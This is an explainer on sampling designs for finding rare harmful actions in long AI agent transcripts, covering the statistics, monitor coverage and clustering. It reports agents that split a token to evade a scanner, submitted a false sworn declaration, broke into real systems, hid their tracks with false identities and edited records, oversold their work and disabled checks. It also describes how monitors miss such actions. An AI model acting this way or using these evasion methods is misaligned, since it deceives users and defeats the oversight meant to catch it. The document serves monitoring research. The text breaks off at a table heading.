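# Adaptive sampling for finding rare harmful actions in long AI agent transcripts

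## What is an oversight team sampling, and what does it want to learn?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, opening web pages, and editing files, reading the result of each action before it takes the next. Developers keep a record of each run. An oversight team, inside or outside the company, reads these records to learn whether the agent did anything harmful, but it has time for only a small part of them. Adaptive sampling is one family of methods for choosing that part. The team starts with a random selection, then uses what it finds to choose what to read next. Ecologists use such methods to survey plants and animals that are scarce and live in clumps. Harmful actions in agent records can also be rare and clustered, since one may take up three steps out of two hundred, and one faulty instruction may cause the same harm in a dozen runs.

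### Transcripts, segments and the archive

A transcript is the full record of one run. It includes the messages, the agent's written reasoning where available, and each call to an outside tool and its result. In the following invented example, an office manager asks an agent to list the copying fees of forty county record offices. The run takes 200 steps, nearly all of them routine. The six steps below come from the middle of the run.

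| Segment | Action | Result | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Opens the website of the 23rd office | The site gives fees only on request | No |
| 112 | Searches the site for a fee table | No match | No |
| 113 | Enters the manager's name in a form reserved for parties to a court case | The form moves to its next page | Yes |
| 114 | Ticks a sworn declaration that the manager is such a party | The form unlocks the "submit" button | Yes |
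| 115 | Submits the form | The office opens a case file and shows the fee | Yes |
| 116 | Copies the fee into the spreadsheet | Saved | No |

Each row is a segment, a short stretch of transcript that someone reads and labels as a unit. The harm here spans three consecutive segments. Real incidents can look much like this. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude, the company's model, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal.

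A transcript segment can be hard to judge without its context. Segment 113, read alone, shows only a person's name being entered into a web form. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a scanner stopped an agent from using an access token. The agent split the token into two disguised fragments and put them back together when the program ran, so the token never appeared in one piece. Each step could pass as acceptable even though the full sequence was not. A reader therefore needs some of the surrounding transcript to label a segment properly, and a "segment reading" has to include the time spent on that context.

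The archive is the set of transcripts from which the team draws its sample, and no sampling design can find an incident in a transcript that the archive leaves out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have had internet access. That September, Anthropic explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had access, and that this set contained a fourth incident.

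A monitor is an automated screen that uses little compute and gives each segment or transcript a risk score. A reviewer, either a person or a stronger model that uses more compute, gives the final label. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The monitor was a first pass that looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to the reviewer, Claude, for closer reading. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

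### Why sample when a monitor reads almost everything?

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among its most powerful models, and it had access to everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's reasoning. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that the system covered tens of millions of transcripts over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming.

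Even coverage on that scale leaves a reason to sample, because reliable review is scarce. The 1,000 alerts account for at most one in 10,000 of the transcripts, which number at least ten million, and for nearly all the others OpenAI depends on the monitor having been right. The missing 0.1% also matters. If that share holds for transcripts as well as for traffic, it amounts to ten thousand or more transcripts, and OpenAI said that they came mainly from bespoke or local setups, so they are not a random sample of its agents' work.

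When Anthropic ran its newer offline monitors on the summer's incidents, they missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The agent's reasoning firmly stated that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

They also raise false alarms, which use up reviewers' time. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each customer conversation just after responding and attach a priority score for human review. With the cut-off set for a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labelled high priority. At a 1% false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags.

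People work through such a queue slowly. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of agents. According to a blogger's commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second automated stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read by hand. At that pace, 10,000 flags would take nearly four years. Human labels can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

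The team has limited reviewer time, so it must choose what to review. It can pick the highest-scoring items, a random sample, or items near a harmful action it has already found. The choice depends on what the team wants to learn, and the published figures do little to help outsiders judge which method is best.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed about offline monitoring, which checks an agent's actions after it has taken them. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well either system works overall. Anthropic gave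 the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flagged, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught every case that employees had reported independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

GovAI asks companies to do five things:

1. Report what fraction of model output they monitor, for each type of deployment.
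2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the monitoring pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of the chance that a real attack is escalated. If a company monitors 90% of its agents' output, its pipeline passes 70% of synthetic attacks to people, and people escalate 80% of what they receive, that chance is about 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 50%, well below each of the three figures. The estimate assumes that attacks are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored traffic, which would be false if an agent avoided monitored channels. It also assumes that real attacks are as easy to recognise as synthetic ones, which is the subject of GovAI's fifth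 request.

Outsiders have had little access, though it is growing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the company's internal report. Anthropic has since promised METR wide access to transcripts and staff for the summer's incidents. The company has also begun to publish a measure of how well it oversees its agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to have outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company.

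### Three aims that pull apart

A team may read transcripts to *find cases* of harmful runs so that it can repair the cause, warn whoever was affected and improve the monitor. It does well if it finds many distinct problems. Or it may want to *estimate prevalence*, the share of transcripts or segments that contain a harmful action, with a margin of error, perhaps to compare two models or to check whether a repair worked. When a search finds nothing, or nothing further, the team wants to *bound what remains*, which means stating with some level of confidence that no more than a certain number of harmful transcripts are left.

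To see how far these can diverge, suppose an archive holds 1,000 transcripts, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer has time to read 20. The monitor gives high scores to 20 transcripts, including eight of the harmful ones. The other two are among the 980 with low scores.

If the reviewer reads the 20 high-scoring transcripts, the team finds eight of the ten cases, which is an excellent result but gives no reliable estimate of prevalence. Eight in 20 is 40%, and the true figure is 1%. Dividing the eight by all 1,000 transcripts gives 0.8%, which is close only because the low-scoring transcripts happen to contain few cases, and nobody has read any of those. If the monitor had missed another kind of harm, with fifty cases among the low-scoring transcripts, the reviewer would have read the same 20 transcripts and reported the same eight cases.

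Suppose the reviewer now draws 20 transcripts at random from the whole archive. The chance of finding no cases is about 82%, so the sample is nearly useless as a search. It does give an unbiased estimate of the number of cases, but a very crude one. Each sampled transcript represents 50 in the archive, so finding one case gives an estimate of 50, and finding none gives an estimate of zero. These estimates would average ten over many repeated samples, but a team draws only one sample.

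Once the team has read the high-scoring transcripts, any harmful case still undiscovered is among the other 980. To bound how many remain, the team should next read transcripts drawn at random from those 980, even though almost all of them will be harmless. Finding no harm in 20 of them would prove little about the rest.

### Inclusion probabilities and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator

A team can get both the high scorers and an unbiased estimate from the same sample, with some trade-off, if it knows how likely it was to read each unit. Statisticians call this chance the inclusion probability and write it $\pi_i$ for unit $i$. In the random draw above, every transcript had $\pi_i = 0.02$. When the reviewer took only the high scorers, 20 transcripts had $\pi_i = 1$ and the other 980 had $\pi_i = 0$.

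The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which bears the names of the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, divides each sampled value by its inclusion probability and adds up the results:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $s$ is the sample, $y_i$ is the value the reviewer records for unit $i$, such as its number of harmful segments, and $\hat{T}$ is the estimated total over the whole archive. A unit that had a one in four chance of entering the sample counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar units left out of the sample.

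For example, an archive might have four transcripts. A contains three harmful segments, C contains one, and B and D contain none, so the true total is 4. The team can read two transcripts. The monitor scores A above B, so the team picks one of them at random, with probability 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. C and D have equal scores, so the team picks one of them with probability 0.5 each. This gives four possible samples.

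| Transcripts read | Chance | Horvitz-Thompson estimate | Finds simply doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 37.5% | 3/0.75 + 1/0.5 = 6 | 8 |
| A and D | 37.5% | 3/0.75 = 4 | 6 |
| B and C | 12.5% | 1/0.5 = 2 | 2 |
| B and D | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 4 | 5.5 |

The last column shows the estimate the team gets if it doubles its finds because it read half the archive. This estimate is too high on average, because the monitor made the team more likely to read A. Dividing by the inclusion probabilities removes the bias exactly. Unit $i$ contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is $y_i$, and these averages sum to the true total.

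Being right on average still leaves plenty of room to be wrong on the day. The spread of the estimates depends also on $\pi_{ij}$, the chance that units $i$ and $j$ both enter the sample:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{T}) = \sum_i \sum_j \left(\pi_{ij} - \pi_i \pi_j\right) \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}\,\frac{y_j}{\pi_j}, \qquad \text{with } \pi_{ii} = \pi_i$$

In the four-transcript archive, A contributes 3 to this sum and C contributes 1. The two coins are independent, so the cross terms are zero and the variance is 4. The standard deviation is 2, which is half the total. A harmful unit with a very small inclusion probability adds the most variance, because it almost never appears in the sample and gets a very large weight when it does.

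The method requires every unit that might be harmful to have an inclusion probability above zero. Suppose the team always reads A and B and never reads C or D. The estimate is then 3 every time, which is wrong, and repeating the sampling will never reveal the error.

The blogger's commentary gives Anthropic's monitoring rates for February to July 2026, which are a practical example of the weights. Anthropic split the monitoring between two monitors. A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

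| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Weight of one find |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking output from common agent scaffolds | All | 1 |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | 25% | 4 |
| Extended-thinking output with signs of tool use | 5% | 20 |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 500 |
| All other traffic | 0.02% | 5,000 |

The weights can be computed from the sampling rates if the monitor picks traffic at random within each row. One harmful action in the last row would stand for 5,000, but the commentary calls coverage there inconsistent, and a team that does not know its real sampling rate cannot compute the weight. Some use was not monitored at all. In one incident, an employee's agent, which the offline monitors did not cover, started further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of computing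 jobs, which led to their discovery. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### The running example

The designs are easiest to compare on one archive whose contents are known in advance. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Transcripts in the archive | 10,000 |
| Segments per transcript | 200 |
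| Segments in all | 2,000,000 |
| Harmful transcripts | 20 |
| Harmful segments | 60, in one run of 3 per harmful transcript |
| Harmful transcripts that share one cause | 12 |
| Harmful transcripts with unrelated causes | 8 |
| Budget | 10,000 segment readings, or 0.5% of all segments |

Prevalence in the same archive is 0.2% by transcript and 0.003% by segment, or about one harmful segment in 33,000. A prevalence figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the team states its unit. The twelve linked transcripts might all come from one scheduled job with a badly worded instruction, like the fee-collecting task above. The other eight are unrelated to them and to one another. A team that cares about causes therefore has nine problems to find, one of which accounts for 60% of the harmful transcripts.

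The budget is enough to read 50 transcripts from beginning to end, about as many as reach Anthropic's researchers in a week, or to read single segments from thousands of transcripts. At one minute per segment, using the whole budget would take 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work. Reading the whole archive at that speed would take one person about 17 years.

The team knows the size of the archive and its own budget, but not that 20 transcripts are harmful or that 12 of them belong together. For now, we also assume that reviewers correctly label every segment they read. Real reviewers miss some harmful segments and flag some harmless ones, but with perfect labels, any difference between two designs comes from which segments the reviewers read.

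## How rare, short and clustered are harmful actions in agent records?

The running example assumes that 0.2% of transcripts are harmful, that the harm in each lasts three segments, and that 12 of the 20 cases share a cause. Changing any of these numbers can change which sampling design works best. Researchers have measured how rare harm is in several archives and have some evidence on clustering, but they know much less about how long a harmful episode lasts.

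### Rarity

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, is one of the few studies that count harmful actions in ordinary work. It covers about 8,600 coding sessions. More than half come from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions from open-source developers, and the rest come from Transluce's own work.

Transluce looked for two behaviours, *overselling* and *monitor evasion*. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens or skips a check on its work without permission, for example by switching off a test that its code fails. Either behaviour counts as severe if it is flagrant, such as inventing a record of human approval, or has serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

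Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts against a written rubric for each behaviour. Transluce had revised the rubrics after trying them on 100 randomly chosen sessions and comparing verdicts with a small set of human labels. Transluce also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict and decide whether it should stand. This check could remove false alarms but could not recover severe cases the judge had missed. The rubrics also required the judge to mark a case as not severe if the transcript left doubt. Both choices lower the severe rates.

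| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The overselling rate in SWE-chat falls by a factor of 19 if only severe cases count. The severe rate is lower in Transluce's own sessions than in SWE-chat, by about the same factor. Neither archive is a random sample of agent use, so 1.9% is not a general rate for coding agents.

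Even within SWE-chat, the 1.9% rate depends heavily on one user, who accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe evasion cases. This is possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agent to break. Without those 41 sessions, the rate would be about 1.1%. Many other sessions had no check to evade, so the rate among sessions that did have one must be higher than 1.9%.

More serious harmful actions are much rarer, and their measured rate depends even more on which transcripts are counted. The four break-ins that Anthropic found amount to one in 120 million transcripts in its widened search, while the three from its original search amount to one in 47,000. The incidents are mostly the same, but the rates differ because the original search covered only runs in which the model might have reached the internet.

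METR has published two relevant collections, but neither can show how common harmful actions are. MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts that METR compiled to test monitors, includes 103 in which a model tried, unprompted, to bypass or ignore the constraints of its task. In another 1,505, METR had instructed the model to misbehave. The 103 make up 1.1% of the remaining 9,414 transcripts, but this is not an estimate of prevalence because METR did not find them by random sampling. It followed up anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and used automated classifiers, then checked each case by hand.

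Most of the other transcripts were never read carefully. METR presumes that 8,229 of them are benign and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the 171 unprompted cases of all kinds that it confirmed. METR warns against treating the frequency of its labels as a base rate.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen are from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 are from public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), and companies shared the last two anonymously. There is no count of the runs that produced these cases, so they can't be used to calculate how often such incidents occur.

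The catalogue also leaves out anything that nobody noticed or reported, so an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in it. This makes it less reassuring that none of the catalogued agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and that METR concludes routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

### Length and position

Transcripts vary a good deal in length. SWE-chat averages about 60 tool calls per session. An archive of past safety tests averages about 100 messages per transcript, calculated from figures in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The running example's transcript, with 200 segments, is therefore long but not extraordinary.

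Measuring how much of a transcript is harmful requires labeling individual steps. For *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) labeled the steps of 430 risky transcripts in which the agent went wrong without any outside attack, for instance by inventing a hotel's address after a lookup failed. They marked 978 steps as risky, an average of 2.3 per risky transcript. Transcripts across the benchmark average 24 steps.

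Of the 430 transcripts, 400 are synthetic, and the researchers inserted one to three risk points into each, so the 2.3 figure is not good evidence of how long harmful episodes naturally are. The other 30 are reconstructions of failures seen in audits of office agents. The researchers also dropped every synthetic transcript on which their three annotators disagreed, which probably makes the remaining cases clearer than those in a real archive.

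*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,518 real runs on software, computer-use and science benchmarks. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For software and computer use, the data also include a label for every step as correct or incorrect. A step here is a thought, an action and its result, much like a segment.

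| Measure | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a failed run | 23 steps | 24 steps |
| Median position of the first mistake | Step 14 | Step 7 |
| Wrong steps per run with any mistake | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |

First mistakes occur at many points in a run, so a reviewer cannot safely skip any fixed part of it. The last row also gives a rough length for a streak of mistakes. If the chance of another wrong step stays the same however long the streak has lasted, the average streak is $1/(1-0.404)$, or 1.7 steps, in software engineering and 2.4 steps in computer use.

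Mistakes are a poor proxy for harm, however, because most are failures of competence, such as a rejected command or an unworkable plan. Rahman and colleagues separately audited the runs for safety and flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. These affected at most 2.6% of runs, the share if each action came from a different run. Three quarters were irreversible, and more than half occurred in steps labelled correct, so a step can advance the task and still do damage.

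Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent cleared files or freed other resources to keep going. But Rahman and colleagues do not report how many steps each episode took or exactly where it fell, so the length of a naturally occurring harmful episode is still unknown. The running example assumes three segments, which is plausible, but no dataset here establishes it.

### Harm that no single segment shows

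In one of Rahman and colleagues' runs, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as a success. A reviewer who knew what was in the directory could recognise the harm from that one step.

Some harm is not visible in any single step. Suppose a project's rules require a separate review agent to check every change, and the coding agent announces that its change is ready without starting that review. The announcement looks normal, and no single segment shows that the review was skipped. The split access token described earlier is another example. Transluce found omissions like the skipped review harder to catch than active misbehaviour, because the judge had to check the entire transcript. It chose not to measure laziness for similar reasons.

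Ordinary failures can be spread out in the same way. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, annotators found no single decisive mistake.

The right sampling unit depends on whether the harm is an action or an omission. A team can find a deleted directory by reading scattered segments, but it will almost never discover a missing review that way, however many segments it reads. To find an omission, a reviewer needs the whole transcript, or at least a summary that lists the required checks and whether the agent ran them. The running example leaves out omissions, so its reviewers can recognise each of the three harmful segments once they have the surrounding context.

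### Four kinds of clustering

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has described a case in which one harmful action led to several more. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, and a single agent took most of them in one sustained line of activity.

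That agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. A reviewer who saw only the creation of an account might think it routine, but finding any of the more obvious actions would have led the reviewer to the others. A team could report this episode as 19 harmful actions, ten harmful runs or one incident.

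Harmful actions can cluster in adjacent steps, as they did here. Mistakes follow the same pattern in Rahman and colleagues' figures, where a wrong step is 11 to 14 times as likely after another wrong step as after a correct one. They conclude that errors spread through a run, but part of the gap may arise because some runs are much harder than others and contain most of the mistakes. Either way, a reviewer who finds one wrong step has good reason to read further in the same transcript.

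Harmful actions can also cluster in *repeated runs of one task*. All ten of AISI's harmful runs came from the same exercise, and all four of Anthropic's incidents came from security tests built by one partner. These cases do not show how much riskier those tasks were than others, but they suggest checking a task's remaining runs after finding one harmful run.

Harm may also be concentrated in one model version. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%) were harmful, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with other models. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Transluce found monitor evasion in 16% of SWE-chat sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% with Opus 4.5, but this difference is also hard to interpret because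 people had used the two models for different work.

The last kind is *a shared loophole*, a flaw in the setup that lets many agents go wrong in the same way. It may be a faulty instruction, a broken safeguard or an answer left where the agent can find it, as in the git-history cases that the review tool Hodoscope later exposed. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. AISI found that a faulty prompt had led agents in several runs to believe they could not solve the task within its intended scope. The prompt was only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

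A team can usually group transcripts by task and model before anyone reads them, but not by a loophole it hasn't discovered yet. The twelve linked cases in the running example may be spread over several tasks and models. If so, the team would have to understand one of them before it knew where to look for the rest.

### Measuring clustering with intraclass correlation

Statisticians measure this kind of clustering with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. For yes-or-no labels in groups of equal size, it is

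$$\rho = \frac{c - p}{1 - p}$$

Here $p$ is the overall share of harmful units, and $c$ is the chance that a unit is harmful given that another unit from its group is harmful. The correlation is zero when harm is unrelated to group, so that $c$ equals $p$, and one when every group is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless.

AISI's figures allow a rough calculation of the correlation, with each model's runs as a group. Ten of 122 runs were harmful, so $p$ is 0.082. Nine of the ten were Mythos 5 runs, and for each of these, eight of the model's other 42 runs were also harmful. The tenth was a GPT-5.6 Sol run, and that model had no other harmful runs. Averaging over the ten harmful runs makes $c$ about $0.9 \times 8/42$, or 0.17, and the correlation about 0.10. The result is approximate because the groups differ in size, and it reflects everything that one model's runs had in common, including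 the accounts and files that agents passed on.

In the running example, the groups can be whole transcripts. A transcript with one known harmful segment has two more among its other 199, so $c$ is about 0.01. The overall share $p$ is only 0.00003, which leaves a correlation of about 0.01. That looks negligible, but it matters when a team reads many segments from the same transcript. The *design effect* measures how much this grouping inflates the variance of an estimate:

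$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of segments read per transcript. Reading all 200 gives $1 + 199 \times 0.01$, or about 3. For estimating prevalence, 10,000 segments from 50 complete transcripts are therefore worth only about 3,300 segments drawn at random from the whole archive.

The correlation between neighbouring segments is much higher, at about 0.67. In each run of three harmful segments, the first two are followed by another harmful segment, so a harmful segment has a two-in-three chance of being followed by another. For the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the same formula gives about 0.38 in software engineering and 0.53 in computer use. If real harms cluster no more tightly than those mistakes, the running example somewhat overstates how well any design that searches next to a known harmful segment would work.

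## How much can uniform spot checks find?

In a uniform sample, every unit in the archive has the same chance of being selected, whatever its risk score. The unit can be a whole transcript or a single segment. In the running example, sampling segments instead of whole transcripts raises the chance of finding any harm from about 10% to about 26%, for the same amount of reading.

### The chance of at least one find

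Suppose a team reads a fraction $f$ of the units in an archive, and $m$ of those units are harmful. The sample misses any particular harmful unit with probability $1-f$. If the misses are independent, it misses all $m$ of them with probability $(1-f)^m$, so

$$P(\text{at least one find}) = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

This formula does not include the size of the archive, so a team that reads 10% of an archive containing ten harmful units has about a 65% chance of finding at least one, whether the archive holds 1,000 units or 10,000. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates the same probability for audits of private datasets. A 10% sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one.

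The misses are not quite independent when the team fixes the size of its sample in advance. Each harmless unit in the sample takes a place that a harmful one could have filled. The exact chance comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$P(\text{at least one find}) = 1 - \binom{N-m}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of units in the archive and $n$ is the number the team reads. The fraction on the right is the share of all possible samples that contain no harmful unit.

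The exact formula matters when harmful units make up a sizeable share of the archive. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, 50 of 100 items are bad and the auditor reads one. The exact chance of finding a bad item is 50%, but the short formula gives 39.5% because it assumes the auditor selects each item independently with 1% probability, and so selects nothing 37% of the time. In the running example, the two formulas differ by less than 0.01 percentage points for a sample of 50 transcripts.

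Another common shortcut uses the prevalence $p$ to estimate the chance of finding at least one case as $1-(1-p)^n$. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) uses it to plan how many transcripts to read. If 5% of transcripts show a flaw and the reviewer never misses one, reading 59 transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw. The shortcut works only if the sample is a small part of the archive. In the running example, a 95% chance requires about 1,500 transcripts by the shortcut, but 1,390 by the exact formula.

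### Three ways to spend 10,000 readings

| Plan | Chance of at least one find | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 whole transcripts | 10% | 278,000 (1,390 transcripts) |
| 10,000 random segments | 26% | 97,000 |
| One random segment from every transcript | 26% | 100,000 (ten per transcript) |

For whole transcripts, $f$ is 0.005 and $m$ is 20, so the chance is $1 - 0.995^{20}$. For random segments, $f$ is still 0.005 but $m$ is 60, so the chance is $1 - 0.995^{60}$. With one segment from every transcript, the reviewer has a 3 in 200 chance of finding the harm in each of the 20 harmful transcripts, which gives an overall chance of $1 - 0.985^{20}$.

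Each of the three plans finds 0.3 harmful segments on average. A reviewer who reads whole transcripts finds them three at a time, and the second and third don't raise the chance of finding any harm. A reviewer who reads scattered segments almost never reads two from the same harmful run, and so reaches about three times as many harmful transcripts. This advantage grows with the length of the harmful run.

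A 26% chance is still poor, and most of it comes from the twelve transcripts that share a cause. The team has only a 1.5% chance of finding any particular one of the eight unrelated cases. At one minute per segment, one person would need about ten months to do the 97,000 readings required for a 95% chance. Reading the 1,390 whole transcripts instead would take more than two years.

Uniform reading is much more practical when misconduct is common. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) found that a reviewer reading randomly chosen agent actions from three sets of coding runs would read an average of 6, 29 and 91 actions, respectively, before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. Misbehaviour made up 1.1% of the actions in the set that took 91, which fits the rule that the average number read is roughly one divided by the prevalence. By the same rule, a reviewer in the running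 example would read about 33,000 segments.

### When a segment needs its context

The 26% figure assumes that a reviewer can judge a segment by reading it once. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested how much single steps reveal in runs where the agent drifted away from its task while using only legitimate tools. They tried nine automated measures of individual steps with three models, and the best combination reached an AUC of 73.5%. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing would score 50%.

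When a model instead scored the whole run on whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, the AUC rose to 97–99%. He and colleagues chose runs in which single steps would look innocent, so scoring the whole run probably helps less when the harm is blatant. More context alone was also not enough, since general-purpose judges did almost equally badly on the subtlest cases whether they had one step, three steps or the full record.

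Checking scattered segments works worst for harm that is visible only across several steps. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), an agent leaks credentials by reading an internal document that contains them and then sending an email. A random sample of 10,000 segments has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including both steps, while a sample of 50 whole transcripts has a 1 in 200 chance.

Reading context also uses up the budget. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at the surrounding turns, for example five before and five after a moment of interest. At eleven readings per judgement, the budget allows only 909 judgements. If the reviewer labels just the middle segment, the chance of finding harm drops from 26% to about 3%. If the reviewer would notice harm anywhere in the eleven segments, the chance is about 11%, hardly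 better than reading whole transcripts.

If the reviewer labels only the chosen segment, scattered reading loses its advantage once each judgement requires reading as many segments as the harmful run contains. In the running example, that is three segments.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest covering more transcripts by reading only the start and end of some. This is a sensible way to get to know an archive, but it gives the middle segments an inclusion probability of zero, so it would never find the false court declaration at segments 113 to 115.

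### Reading every k-th segment

In systematic sampling, the team picks a random starting point and then reads every $k$-th segment. Environmental agencies use the same idea to look for contaminated soil. *Sampling Strategies* (2018), from West Virginia's Department of Environmental Protection, recommends a regular grid for sites with no background information, partly because a grid keeps samples from falling too close together. *Sample Spacing*, from ITRC, a coalition of US environmental regulators, advises placing samples closer together than the distance over which measurements are correlated.

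For transcripts, the spacing rule is exact. Reading every $k$-th segment always touches a harmful run of at least $k$ segments, and touches a shorter run of length $L$ with probability $L/k$. To be certain of touching every three-segment run in the archive, the team would have to read every third segment, or about 667,000 segments, 67 times its budget.

However, the reviewer can check 150 transcripts at that spacing. This gives a 26% chance of finding harm, the same as scattering single segments over the whole archive, because the reviewer reads exactly one segment of each harmful run in those transcripts. If the harm lasted only one segment, the chance would fall to 10%, no worse than for reading 50 whole transcripts. The reviewer still doesn't see two thirds of the context.

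Systematic sampling can go wrong when the agent's behaviour is periodic. Suppose an agent repeatedly edits a file, runs the tests, saves the change and reports progress, with one segment for each step. A reviewer who reads every twentieth segment will see the same step every time, because twenty is a multiple of four. If the agent tampers with the tests while running them, three-quarters of the possible starting points will give a sample with no tampering.

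Evenly spaced readings can line up with a repeating pattern in the archive. With a budget of 10,000 readings, a reviewer would naturally read every 200th segment. Every transcript in the running example has 200 segments, so the reviewer would read the same position in each one. If the twelve linked transcripts all go wrong at the same step, the reviewer finds either all twelve or none, and the chance of finding any falls from 26% to about 13%.

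Choosing a new random position in each transcript restores the 26%. When reading several segments per transcript, the team can choose a new random start each time and avoid spacings that match a known cycle. Using several starts also helps the team estimate the margin of error. With a single start, most pairs of segments can't appear in the same sample, so their joint inclusion probability $\pi_{ij}$ is zero and the team can't estimate the variance without bias.

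### What clustering costs

The design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, is $1 + (b-1)\rho$ for a team that reads $b$ segments per transcript. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is about 0.01 for segments drawn at random from a transcript. The table applies the formula to the 10,000-reading budget. The last column assumes the team also uses five readings per transcript to learn what the task is, which leaves fewer readings for the sampled segments.

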